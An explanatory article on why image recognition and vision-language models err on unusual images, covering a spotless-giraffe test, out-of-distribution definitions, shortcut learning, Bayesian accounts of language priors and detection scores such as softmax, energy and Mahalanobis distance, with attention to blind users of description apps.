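# Why image recognition and scene description systems fail on unusual images

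## Image recognition, scene description and what counts as an unfamiliar image

Image recognition systems name what a picture shows, and scene description systems write a sentence or more about it. Both learn from large collections of images, most of them paired with labels or captions. These images mostly show ordinary things in ordinary settings. The systems make more mistakes on unusual images, and the mistakes can be hard to spot because the wrong answer is fluent and fits what a similar picture would normally contain. Many blind people who use AI descriptions cannot check them against the picture, as a sighted person could.

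Photographs of a giraffe born without spots are a small example of unfamiliar images. The plain brown reticulated giraffe was born at Brights Zoo in Tennessee on 31 July 2023, and the zoo's director told CBS News that the last recorded case was in Tokyo in 1972. In *AI vs a giraffe with no spots*, the AI Weirdness blogger tested photographs of the calf on the public demonstration pages of MMICL and InstructBLIP, two models that take an image and a question and reply in text. MMICL did not mention the missing spots. InstructBLIP answered indirect questions with a lot of detail, much of it spurious, including a pink umbrella. Asked outright whether anything was unusual about the coat, it correctly answered once that the plain brown was rare, but did not do so again over several repeats. In one reply, it claimed that the giraffe was wearing a coat and that this was common practice with giraffes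 in captivity. Given the options "striped, spotted, or plain", it answered "striped", but it answered "spotted" when that option came first.

The blogger calls the test "entirely unscientific", and both models date from 2023, well behind those in use now. The result for a baby giraffe with normal spots also complicates the test's lesson, because InstructBLIP gave the same range of answers for it, including "striped". The model was therefore not identifying coat patterns reliably on any giraffe. A guess of "spotted" is correct for an ordinary giraffe, though, so people don't notice that the model was guessing.

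### From pixels to words

To a computer a photograph is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel. A classifier turns that grid into one label from a fixed list. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, set out the steps. A neural network first condenses the grid into a shorter list of numbers, the features, which might vary with the texture of fur or the outline of an ear. From the features a final layer computes one score per label, known as a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities:

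p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Here x is the image and y its label. The label with the highest probability becomes the answer.

The probabilities across the list of labels always add up to one, and the list has no entry for "something else" unless a designer adds one. Suppose a classifier with two labels computes a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". Softmax gives "cat" a probability of 95%. Logits of −3 and −6 would give the same 95%, because softmax depends only on the difference between them, so "cat" can get a high probability even when both labels have low scores. Li and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane, which a cat–dog classifier may label with high confidence if the picture happens to contain whatever features separate cats from dogs, although an aeroplane looks like neither.

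Older captioning models have a similar first half. The second half writes a sentence one word at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the image and the words already written, then picks one and repeats. The probability of a whole caption w₁, …, w_T is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_T | x) = p(w₁ | x) × p(w₂ | x, w₁) × … × p(w_T | x, w₁, …, w_{T−1})

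The probability of each word in a caption depends on both the picture and the words before it. After "a giraffe with brown", the word "spots" is likely whatever the picture shows, because captions tend to continue that way, and only strong evidence from the image will make another word more likely.

A vision-language model (VLM) also writes word by word, but it uses a large language model already trained on an enormous amount of text. In a common design, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer then converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The picture and the user's question form one sequence, which the language model continues with an answer. MMICL and InstructBLIP are early VLMs. Many VLMs pick each word partly at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same question about the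 same photograph can get different answers. This may be why InstructBLIP was right about the calf once.

Multimodal large language models let blind and low-vision (BLV) people ask about the detail they need and then ask follow-up questions. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) names Seeing AI, Be My AI and Envision among the apps that now use these models. Seeing AI is a free Microsoft app that reads mail, identifies products and describes photographs. Be My AI is part of Be My Eyes, which also connects users to sighted volunteers. Google has added image descriptions to TalkBack, Android's screen reader (software that speaks what is on a screen). In September 2026, Android Authority reported on Guided Vision, a Google feature that describes what is in front of a phone's camera. Meta offers spoken scene descriptions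 on its glasses. Apple (2026) announced in May that VoiceOver, the iPhone's screen reader, would give fuller image descriptions and answer follow-up questions about the camera view, with a footnote telling users not to rely on it for navigation, in high-risk situations or for medical diagnosis. The image descriptions arrived with iOS 27 in September, and *勝手に選出👑iOS 27の便利な新機能Top3* (LUCA, 2026), a blind user's list of favourite features, ranks them first.

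### The training distribution and departures from it

Whether an image is unfamiliar to a model depends on the model's training distribution, the pattern of common and rare cases that its training images and their labels or texts follow. For a classifier, this is a joint probability P(x, y), which describes how often each pairing of image and label would appear if data collection continued in the same way. It is the product of P(x), how likely each sort of image is, and P(y|x), how likely each label is for a given image. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike those that this data collection would produce, and all other inputs are in-distribution.

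*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x), the distribution of images, while P(y|x), the relationship between image and label, stays the same. For example, a dog looks different in fog, in a cartoon or in a photograph from directly overhead, but the correct label is still "dog".

Semantic shift is a change in what the pictures show, so that the correct label is one for which the training probability P(y) was zero. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier to which someone uploads a selfie. None of the classifier's labels is correct, so being better at distinguishing foods would not help. They write semantic shift as P(y) ≠ P′(y), where P′ is the distribution of the images the model is used on. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it also holds when a known label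 only becomes more common, as giraffes do when a model trained on web images is used at a zoo. The survey excludes such cases by requiring that out-of-distribution (OOD) images share no labels with the training data.

Semantic shift also changes P(x), because images of a new kind of object look different. Semantic shift and covariate shift are still distinct, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as independent axes. For a classifier trained on photographs of cars and trucks, a photograph of a bicycle is a semantic shift, a sketch of a truck is a covariate shift, and a sketch of a bicycle is both.

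The line between them depends on the list of labels. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) notes that "beach" and "snow" might be only backgrounds in some datasets, while ImageNet-21K, which has some 21,000 categories, includes them as labels. Moving a dog from a lawn to a beach is a covariate shift for a model that names animals, but it changes the right answer for a model that names places. The spotless giraffe is ambiguous in the same way. If the label is "giraffe", the calf is a covariate shift, an odd-looking member of a known class, but if the label is "giraffe with a plain coat", it belongs to a class that the training data may never have contained.

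Semantic shift also varies in degree. Li and colleagues separate near OOD, where the new images somewhat resemble the training images, from far OOD, where they are plainly different. For a cat–dog classifier, a fox is near and an aeroplane is far. Tests also differ in this way. Yang and colleagues describe one that trains a model on CIFAR-10, which contains ten kinds of animal and vehicle, and then mixes in SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Another trains a model on six of the ten handwritten digits and holds back the other four. A detector that flags house numbers, which look little like frogs or lorries, may well miss a held-back 7 because it looks much like a 1.

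None of these terms distinguishes unusual content from unusual capture, a difference that matters a great deal to BLV people. The photographs of the calf had unusual content because they showed a rare animal in a normal picture. Unusual capture means that an ordinary subject, such as a kitchen or medicine box, is blurred, tilted, dark or half out of frame. It is nearly always covariate shift, because the correct label stays the same as long as enough of the object is visible. Unusual content can be either kind of shift. LUCA, who is totally blind and finds it hard to take clear photographs, describes a workaround for capture, which is to film while moving the phone across the scene, pause the video by ear, have VoiceOver describe the frame, adjust, and save the best frame as a photograph. This method depends on how well VoiceOver describes the frames.

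### Answering correctly and noticing

People who study unfamiliar inputs pursue two easily confused goals. They want a system to answer correctly on these inputs, which is called generalisation, or to notice that an input is unfamiliar so that it can decline, give a warning or hand over to a person, which is called detection. Detectors usually compute a number for each input and compare it with a threshold. Yang and colleagues pair generalisation with covariate shift, because a correct label exists, and detection with semantic shift, where a model "should not make any prediction".

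A detector that flags every odd-looking picture will reject images that the model could have classified. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises existing test sets for either leaving out altered images of known classes or counting them as out-of-distribution (OOD). Counting them as OOD contradicts the aim of building a model that works beyond its training data. If the model correctly labels a dog in fog as "dog", the detector has no reason to flag the image. Yang and colleagues also discuss a broader definition, in which OOD inputs are those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". They name medical image classification as a field where a system may have to be very conservative and reject anything that deviates from its training data.

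The division between generalisation and detection suits description tools badly, because a useful description can require both. Given the photograph of the calf, a tool should name the animal, mention that its coat is plain and add that this is rare. InstructBLIP managed this in its one good reply. For a blurred photograph of a medicine label, a correct reading is best and a request for another picture is acceptable. A confident guess at the dose is dangerous, and a tool can avoid it either by reading better or by detecting that it cannot read the label.

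### Models that learned from the web

These definitions work well when a model has a fixed list of labels and a training set that researchers can inspect, but most VLMs have neither. VLMs can produce any sentence, and Lin and colleagues argue that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is then "ill-defined", because concepts are open-ended and combine freely. For example, giraffes and plain brown animals are both common in web images, but nobody listing concepts would have thought to include a plain brown giraffe. Lin and colleagues add that the makers of most mainstream VLMs keep the models closed or release only their parameters, so outsiders cannot check what the training data contained. Testing models on ever more obscure objects doesn't help much either, because the training data are so broad that they may well include those objects, and such a test would have little to do with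 what people photograph.

Pictures of the spotless giraffe calf were new to the internet in August 2023, which AI Weirdness suggested as one reason for the failures. A public vote on her name and international news coverage followed, and then WHYY reported that another spotless giraffe had been seen on a reserve in Namibia. A model trained on web data collected since then has probably had examples of spotless giraffes, with captions that point out the missing spots. The same photograph may therefore be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to its successor, but developers seldom publish the information needed to check.

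One response is to define unfamiliar images by the user's class names instead of the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well an image matches a phrase, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by typing in class names. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue that "different from the training data" no longer works as a definition for a model trained on such a wide range of images. They instead call an image out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes the user named. An ordinary giraffe is then OOD for someone who typed "cat" and "dog", while the spotless giraffe calf is in-distribution for anyone who typed "giraffe". This rule works for sorting pictures, but it does not indicate how well the model will handle a picture, and people who use description tools do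 not type in lists of class names.

For open-ended description, therefore, unfamiliarity has to be defined by the training data, and the definition can be strict or loose. Under the strictest definition, an image is unfamiliar only if what it shows was absent from the data. This carries over the classifier's condition, P(y) = 0, but hardly anyone outside the developer can verify it. Whether an image qualifies also depends on how finely one describes it. For example, a photograph taken this morning is absent from every existing model's training data, even though the data includes almost every kind of object in the photograph.

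Rarity is a looser standard, under which the data contained such images, but few of them. It suits web data better because rarity comes in degrees, though someone still has to choose a cut-off. However, the word "shift" fits rare images poorly, because a shift is a relation between two whole distributions. Li and colleagues point out that an outlier may come from a thinly populated part of the training distribution, without any change of distribution. A giraffe without spots, which appears once in several decades, is arguably an example.

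An image can also count as unfamiliar when the training data only weakly links what it shows to the words for it. An umbrella may appear in many street photographs whose captions mention only the parade, so the model gets little training in connecting umbrellas with their name. Lin and colleagues build their test set on a version of this idea. It can explain errors on things that are neither new nor rare, such as objects at the edge of the frame, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "unfamiliar" and is harder to measure than a simple count. For today's description tools, rarity and weak links are still more useful criteria than absence, because researchers can almost never show that something was absent from the training data.

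### Unfamiliar inputs, hard inputs and hallucinations

An unfamiliar image is not necessarily hard to recognize. A classifier trained on photographs may label a cartoon dog correctly. Familiar objects can also be hard. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues in which Seeing AI and OrCam, a wearable reading device, correctly identified 100% of the words on printed material such as magazines but only 13% on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. Pill bottles are everyday objects, but their text curves out of view. The bottles could also count as OOD if text readers learn mostly from flat pages, and often an image will be both OOD and hard. Li and colleagues similarly note that a classifier may be uncertain between two labels because a typical image is ambiguous, which does not indicate that the image is OOD.

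A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. Lin and colleagues observe that out-of-distribution (OOD) data can trigger hallucinations, but that not all hallucinations arise from distribution shift. The giraffe test supports this. InstructBLIP hallucinated about a familiar animal when it called a normally spotted baby giraffe striped. MMICL failed on an unfamiliar animal when it did not mention that a giraffe had no spots, but a count of hallucinations would leave out this failure because an omission is not in itself a false statement.

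Lin and colleagues describe some recent detection research that deliberately blurs these distinctions by labeling an image OOD if the model gets it wrong and in-distribution if the model gets it right. This is sensible for building a detector meant to flag wrong answers, but it makes "models fail on OOD images" true by definition. Finding out whether unusual images cause more errors, and why, requires a measure of unusualness that does not depend on the errors.

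## Theoretical explanations of why models err on unusual images

The way developers train image models already gives a reason to expect more errors on rare images than on common ones. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model does well on average over a large set of examples. The standard method is empirical risk minimisation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write it as a search for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. For n examples, that is

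θ̂ = arg min_θ (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; x_n, y_n)]

Here x₁ is the first training image, y₁ is its correct label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the model gives the correct label less probability. When a VLM learns to generate text, the label at each step is the next word.

Each image counts equally in this average, so each kind of image counts in proportion to how common it is. Suppose one photograph in 1,000 shows an animal in an odd setting. A model that gets all of these wrong and everything else right is 99.9% accurate. A change that fixed them all but caused errors on 0.2% of the ordinary photographs would make the average worse, so training would push the model away from it.

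The argument assumes that a model must lose accuracy on one kind of image to gain it on another, but large networks often don't have to. Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, mostly waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A standard network learned to label every training image correctly, including those 56. On new images, it was right 97.3% of the time on average, but only 60.0% of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It had fitted the rare images without learning anything from them that applied reliably to new ones. The trade-off did appear when Sagawa and colleagues restricted the network so strongly that it could no longer fit every training image. Accuracy on the worst combination fell to 35.7% even on the training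 images, while average accuracy on new images was still 95.7%.

### Shortcuts and the cow on the beach

Training a model to minimize average loss also favors any cue that usually works, even one unrelated to the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a "shortcut" as a decision rule that performs well on data like the training data and fails on data that differ systematically from it. Its best-known example, a cow away from grass, comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial tagging service on photographs of cows. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows in an alpine pasture. For cows by the sea, its top five tags included "water" and "beach" but not "cow", and the closest was "mammal".

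A calculation with invented numbers shows why a well-trained model might misclassify a cow on a beach. Suppose half of the training pictures show cows and half show other animals. Grass appears in 95% of the cow pictures and 5% of the others. A cow-like body shape appears in 90% of the cow pictures and 10% of the others. Within each group, the two cues are independent. A picture of a cow on a beach has the right shape but no grass. The shape favours "cow" by 9 to 1, and the missing grass favours "not cow" by 19 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 9 to 19 for "cow", a probability of 9/28, or about 32%.

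The 32% estimate matches the training distribution, where about 32% of pictures with a cow-like shape and no grass show cows. But the model's label follows the grass whenever the two cues conflict, so it is right on 95% of all pictures and wrong on every cow without grass. A model that used only shape would be right on 90% of all pictures and on 90% of the cows on beaches. Minimising average loss selects the first model, although the second is much better at recognising cows on beaches.

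Ordinary tests do not reveal the problem, because developers usually split one collection of images at random into training and test sets, which makes grass as reliable a cue in one as in the other. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that learns to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In training, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network does well on new drawings with the same arrangement but can only guess when the shapes change corners, because it had learned their positions.

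In Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues' *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the random split is part of the problem. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the link between cows and pasture is unstable, and mixing the two collections throws this sign away. Their alternative goal is to minimise the worst risk over a set of environments e, such as countries or cameras, where R^e(f) is the average loss of a model f in environment e:

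R^OOD(f) = max_e R^e(f)

By this measure, the model that relies on grass does badly because the set of environments could include a beach. The difficulty is that the set also has to include environments nobody has photographed.

The calculation assumes that the model weighs its cues optimally. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that networks can weigh them less well. They distinguish a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the pixels. In one experiment, a standard image network classified pictures of a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied on its colour more than the best possible classifier would, even when the square's colour predicted the label better. Backgrounds usually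 cover more of a photograph than the object does, so a real network might rely on the grass even if grass were only 85% reliable. Linear models showed little of this bias, and the bias grew as networks gained layers. Hermann and colleagues also proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, a common nonlinear step produces the bias and a linear network lacks it.

But a new location changes more than the background. Beery and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, and its error rate rose from 19% at the cameras used in training to 41% at new ones in the same region. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rate still rose, from 8% to 20%. Cropping removes most of the background, so differences in lighting and camera angle probably account for much of the remaining rise.

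### Expectations and evidence

A five-legged dog on a lawn has no misleading background. What misleads the model here is the dog itself, because nearly every dog it learned from had four legs. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining an expectation with evidence, describes how strong that pull should be:

P(five | image) / P(four | image) = [P(image | five) / P(image | four)] × [P(five) / P(four)]

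The last factor is the prior, which is the odds, before anyone looks at the picture, that the dog has five legs rather than four. The factor before it is the strength of the visual evidence, which is how much more likely this picture would be if the dog had five legs than if it had four.

Suppose, again for illustration, that one dog picture in 100,000 shows five legs and the rest show four, so the prior odds of five are about 1 to 100,000. If the visual evidence favours five by 1,000 to 1, multiplying the two leaves four 100 times as likely as five. If the evidence favours five by 1,000,000 to 1, five becomes 10 times as likely as four. The prior is useful on typical pictures because a fifth leg-like shape in a blurred photograph is far more often a tail, a stick or part of a second dog than a leg. A model without the prior would often report five-legged dogs by mistake.

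A model's prior can cause errors when the model underestimates the evidence in an image or when the prior is wrong for the images it is given. A clear photograph may favor an unusual answer by 1,000,000 to 1, but the model may treat that evidence as much weaker. The prior may be wrong because someone who asks how many legs a dog has may be asking because the dog looks odd, which makes an unusual number more likely than it is among dogs in general. In a test set where half the dogs have five legs, the correct prior odds of five legs are even.

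Several papers describe VLM errors in these terms. *Breaking the Illusion* (2026) treats hallucination as a loss of balance between a language prior and the visual evidence, in which the prior dominates. *Residual Decoding* (2026) defines the language prior as P(y | x), the probability of an answer y given the question x without the image v. Dividing the probability with the image by the probability without it isolates what the image contributes, and by Bayes' rule

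P(y | x, v) / P(y | x) = P(v | x, y) / P(v | x)

A researcher can measure the prior by asking a model the question without the picture. This prior differs from the frequency of five-legged dogs in training photographs, and it varies between models. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) compared six models' answers without an image and found agreement below 80%.

Nothing in a VLM is known to look up the frequency of five-legged dogs and multiply it by a likelihood. Bayes' rule is a model of the behaviour, and its value depends on how well it predicts answers. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four open VLMs an image and a text passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one. They blurred the images and scrambled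 the passages by varying amounts. In logarithms, Bayes' rule turns into a sum, and they predicted each model's preference s for the passage's answer as

s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

where e_T and e_V are the evidence from text and image, π₀ is the prior, and β_T and β_V are weights fitted to each model and dataset. The evidence and the prior came from separate questions with only one source, or neither, present. The formula explained 80–86% of the variation in three of the models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. It did much better than the assumption that a model simply follows whichever source gives the more confident answer. With both weights fixed at one, as strict Bayesian reasoning requires, the predictions were clearly worse, and Barua and colleagues do not claim that the models are rational.

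In that experiment the image conflicted with a passage of text, whereas the dog conflicts with something learned in training. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, tested the second kind of conflict on eleven open models, using pictures such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. Models were more likely to give the answer the image supported when the image was clearer or the prior was weaker, and the two effects added up in log-odds, as Bayes' rule predicts. Both effects were statistically reliable on ten of the eleven models, but together they explained only 3–10% of the deviance, a measure of how far predicted probabilities miss the actual answers, on images held back from the fitting. The Bayesian account therefore predicts the direction of the errors correctly but is little help in predicting which images a model will get wrong.

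### How a VLM inherits its expectations

Both the image encoder and the language model can bias a VLM toward what is typical. An encoder such as CLIP learns to match images with their captions, so its training does little to preserve details that don't help distinguish one caption from another. If it encodes every dog with roughly the same features, the number of legs may be lost before the language model receives any input. Encoders can also pass on shortcuts. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, standard networks label a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant because they rely heavily on texture.

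The language model contributes information about which words go together. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) compared each object invented by older captioning models with the predictions of a model that had only the image and a model that had only the preceding words, to see which source the error came from. One system described "a plate of food with broccoli and a fork" where there was no fork. The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the words-only model ranked "fork" first, so the fork probably came from the language side. The systems that invented more objects tended to make errors that matched the words-only model's predictions. Most systems also invented objects more often when tested on pairs of objects that had not occurred together in the training captions. The share of captions with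 an invented object rose from 8.4% to 11.3% for one leading system and from 15.4% to 21.3% for a simpler one.

Captions also contribute to these errors, because people write down only what seems worth saying. Linguists call the resulting gap between text and the world "reporting bias". In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues explain that speakers give only as much information as the listener needs. People write "a cat and a dog" rather than "a cat left of a dog", and "a group of cats" rather than "six cats". Using keyword searches and hand-checked samples, Kamath and colleagues estimate that 1.7% of the captions in LAION-2B, a web collection of some two billion images, involve counting, and only 0.1% describe what is absent. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. Captions written by AI also have this problem, because the language models that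 write them learned mostly from human text.

Reporting bias mostly removes routine statements from captions, because people rarely mention what is obvious. Kamath and colleagues note, for example, that "green banana" is a more common phrase than "yellow banana". Captions also rarely say how many legs an ordinary dog has, so a model gets little practice connecting the word "four" with four visible legs and may rely instead on what it learned about dogs from general text. Captions that mention absent things can also fail to correct a model. On a test of phrases with "not", Kamath and colleagues found that open versions of CLIP scored 12–16%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models tend to ignore the negation. Such a model might treat "giraffe without spots" as another caption for a giraffe with spots.

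### Two accounts of the same error

There are two rival explanations for why a VLM says that a five-legged dog has four legs. The first is that the model fails to extract the detail. Either its internal numbers for the picture are nearly the same as they would be for a four-legged dog, or it has no working procedure for counting legs. In both cases, changing how it weighs its expectations would not produce the right answer. The second is that the model extracts the detail but does not use it. Its internal numbers distinguish five legs from four, and it could count them, but its answer follows the expectation that dogs have four legs. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, call this second failure "visual ignorance".

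Both accounts predict the same wrong answer, because a model that extracts nothing from the image also relies on its expectation. Under the Bayesian formula with the illustrative prior of 1 to 100,000, a model that extracts evidence of 1,000 to 1 and gives it full weight ends up at 100 to 1 for "four". A model that extracts evidence of 1,000,000 to 1 but gives it half weight in the logarithmic sum, which reduces it to 1,000 to 1, reaches the same odds. Error counts on unusual images therefore cannot distinguish the two models.

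A model may miscount an animal's legs because it cannot extract the number from the picture, or because it can but gives the number it expects. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, propose first showing the model a few solved examples, such as a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot with the correct counts, without changing its parameters. These examples add no information about the new picture, so they should not help a model that cannot extract the number. If the model can extract it, its answer should change, because the examples make clear that the task is to count what is visible. The improvement should also be concentrated on pictures that contradict the expectation, because the expected answer was already correct on ordinary pictures. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in larger models, with less benefit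 where the underlying skill was weak.

This prediction is clearest at the extremes. Examples that include several five-legged animals also raise the prior odds of five legs. If those odds rose from 1:100,000 to 1:2, visual evidence favoring five legs by only 1,000:1 would bring the final odds to 500:1 in favor of five. A model that is mediocre at extracting information from images could therefore improve as well, even if it had never discounted clear visual evidence.

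If the second account is right and an expectation overrules the visual detail, a simple program trained on the model's internal numbers should be able to read the correct count even when the model's answer is wrong. If the encoder lost the detail, as in the first account, the program should fail. Success would show that the information is there, but not that the rest of the model can use it. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that fits neither account neatly, in which the internal numbers contain a fine visual detail and no expectation overrules it, but the language model has no word for it.

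Even tests designed to separate the explanations can fail to do so. *VLind-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts models through a series of checks before attributing an error to the language prior. For a picture of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, a model must correctly state that the real statue holds a torch, recognise the statue in the picture, and accept the sword when a written description mentions it. The last check is useful because some models reject any statement that contradicts common sense, whether it comes from text or an image. But the recognition check covers only the statue and not the sword. A model that passes and then reports a torch may have detected the sword and still answered from the language prior, or it may have failed to detect the sword.

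### What theory cannot settle

These arguments can't establish how large the effects are in a system that people use. The cow calculation depends on the reliability of each cue, and the Bayesian one depends on the prior and the strength of the evidence. Outsiders cannot count the five-legged dogs in private training data, and no formula gives the strength of the evidence in a particular photograph. One system may also fail in both ways, losing small details in the encoder and overriding large ones later.

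Theory is no better at predicting what happens as models and datasets grow. A larger model may get stronger evidence from a picture, but it may also learn the regularities of ordinary pictures more thoroughly. Ten times as much data contains about ten times as many five-legged dogs, which helps a model learn what they look like, but if their proportion stays at one in 100,000, the prior does not change. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that scaling up datasets does not make shortcuts disappear. In Kamath and colleagues' tests of 32 open versions of CLIP, more computing power did not improve accuracy on spatial relations. It did improve counting, but far too slowly to reach human accuracy. Several commercial VLMs from 2024 scored above 90% on the same spatial test, but their developers have not published enough to show whether size or better-chosen data explains the scores.

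Researchers disagree about whether larger models rely less on expectation when it conflicts with the image. Lee and colleagues report that reliance on the language prior shrinks as the language model grows. Ma and colleagues, who tested 24 models on pictures of rare but possible scenes, conclude that this reliance "does not improve with scale", but their own totals mostly show that it does. For questions a model got wrong without the image, they count how often it repeats the same answer when given the image. This rate falls from 51.5% for the smallest InternVL3.5 model to 30.0% for the largest, and from 63.2% to 37.0% in the Qwen2.5-VL family. GPT-5.5 has the lowest rate, 26.0%. It got about 30% of these questions wrong in all, so nearly nine in ten of its remaining errors repeated the answer it had given without the image. Larger models make fewer of these errors, but when they are wrong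 they still usually give the expected answer.

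## Methods for detecting unfamiliar images

A model that mislabels a spotless giraffe would do less harm if the system flagged the picture as unfamiliar. To decide whether to flag an image, a detector computes a number called the out-of-distribution (OOD) score and compares it with a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold using only familiar images, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of them, because they cannot collect a representative sample of unfamiliar images in advance.

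### Scores from a classifier's logits

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability of the classifier's top label:

MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

One method scores an image by the highest softmax probability the classifier assigns to any class, and a low score marks the image as unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed this score as a baseline in 2016, and Li and colleagues note that it still performs well against newer, more elaborate ones. Its weakness is that softmax ignores the overall level of the logits, so a cat–dog classifier gives the same confidence for logits of −3 and −6 as for 4 and 1.

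Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps the overall level of the logits. The energy of an image is

E(x) = −T × log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z_K/T))

where log is the natural logarithm and T is a constant called the temperature, here set to 1. High logits give a low energy, which counts as familiar. For the cat–dog classifier, the energy is about −4.0 for logits of 4 and 1, but about +3.0 for logits of −3 and −6.

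The two scores can conflict. For example, a classifier with three labels might compute the logits (6, 1, 0) for image A and (10, 9, 9) for image B.

- For image A, the exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 407.1. The top probability is 403.4/407.1, or 0.99, and the energy is −log(407.1), or about −6.0.
- For image B, the exponentials are about 22,026, 8,103 and 8,103, which add up to about 38,233. The top probability is 0.58, and the energy is about −10.6.

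Image B is less familiar than image A by maximum softmax probability but more familiar by energy. Image B could be a photograph of a husky, given to a classifier whose labels are three similar breeds. The photograph would contain strong evidence for that sort of dog but little evidence for one breed over the others. The energy score would then correctly indicate that the image is familiar. The softmax score would still be more useful for judging whether the label is correct, because a probability of 0.58 leaves a 42% chance of the wrong breed.

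A short formula connects the two scores. With T = 1,

log MSP(x) = E(x) + z_max

where z_max is the highest logit. For image A, this is −6.009 + 6 = −0.009, the logarithm of 0.99. Liu and colleagues point out that familiar images tend to have a lower energy and a higher top logit, so adding the two cancels much of the signal.

Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of images like those in the training set. The loss on a training image is −z_y + log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)), where z_y is the logit of the correct label. Training raises z_y relative to the other logits, and in their account this lowers the energy because z_y usually dominates the sum. But adding 5 to every logit of an image leaves the loss unchanged while lowering the energy by 5. The loss therefore does not directly control the overall level of the logits, which the energy score depends on, so developers have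 to test whether familiar images have lower energy in a particular model.

### Distance in feature space

Other scores use the classifier's features instead of its logits. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance. A developer runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class. The developer also measures how much each feature varies within a class and how the features vary together. For a new image, the score is the distance to the nearest class average:

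d(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

Here e(x) is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for less if the feature often varies that much. For example, if two unrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, an image that is 5 units from the nearest average on only the first feature has a distance of 5²/1 = 25. An image that is 10 units away on only the second has a distance of 10²/100 = 1, so it is much more ordinary.

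This score can flag some unfamiliar images that a classifier labels with confidence. An image of an aeroplane may fall well on the "cat" side of the boundary between cats and dogs but still be far from the average cat image.

### Scores from image–text models

CLIP and similar models allow detection without any training on the classes of interest. Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, build on a standard score called maximum concept matching (MCM). The user supplies a list of class names, and each name goes into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP converts every phrase t_j into a list of numbers T(t_j) and the image into a list I(x). The cosine similarity between two lists measures how closely they point in the same direction. A softmax over the similarities then gives the score:

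MCM(x) = max_j exp(cos(I(x), T(t_j))/τ) / [exp(cos(I(x), T(t₁))/τ) + … + exp(cos(I(x), T(t_K))/τ)]

This is the maximum softmax probability with similarities in place of logits. The score depends heavily on the temperature τ. With a τ of 1, which MCM normally uses, an image with a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat" gets a "dog" score of about 0.52. CLIP's own scaling, which multiplies similarities by 100, would give a score above 0.9999 and make almost any picture look familiar.

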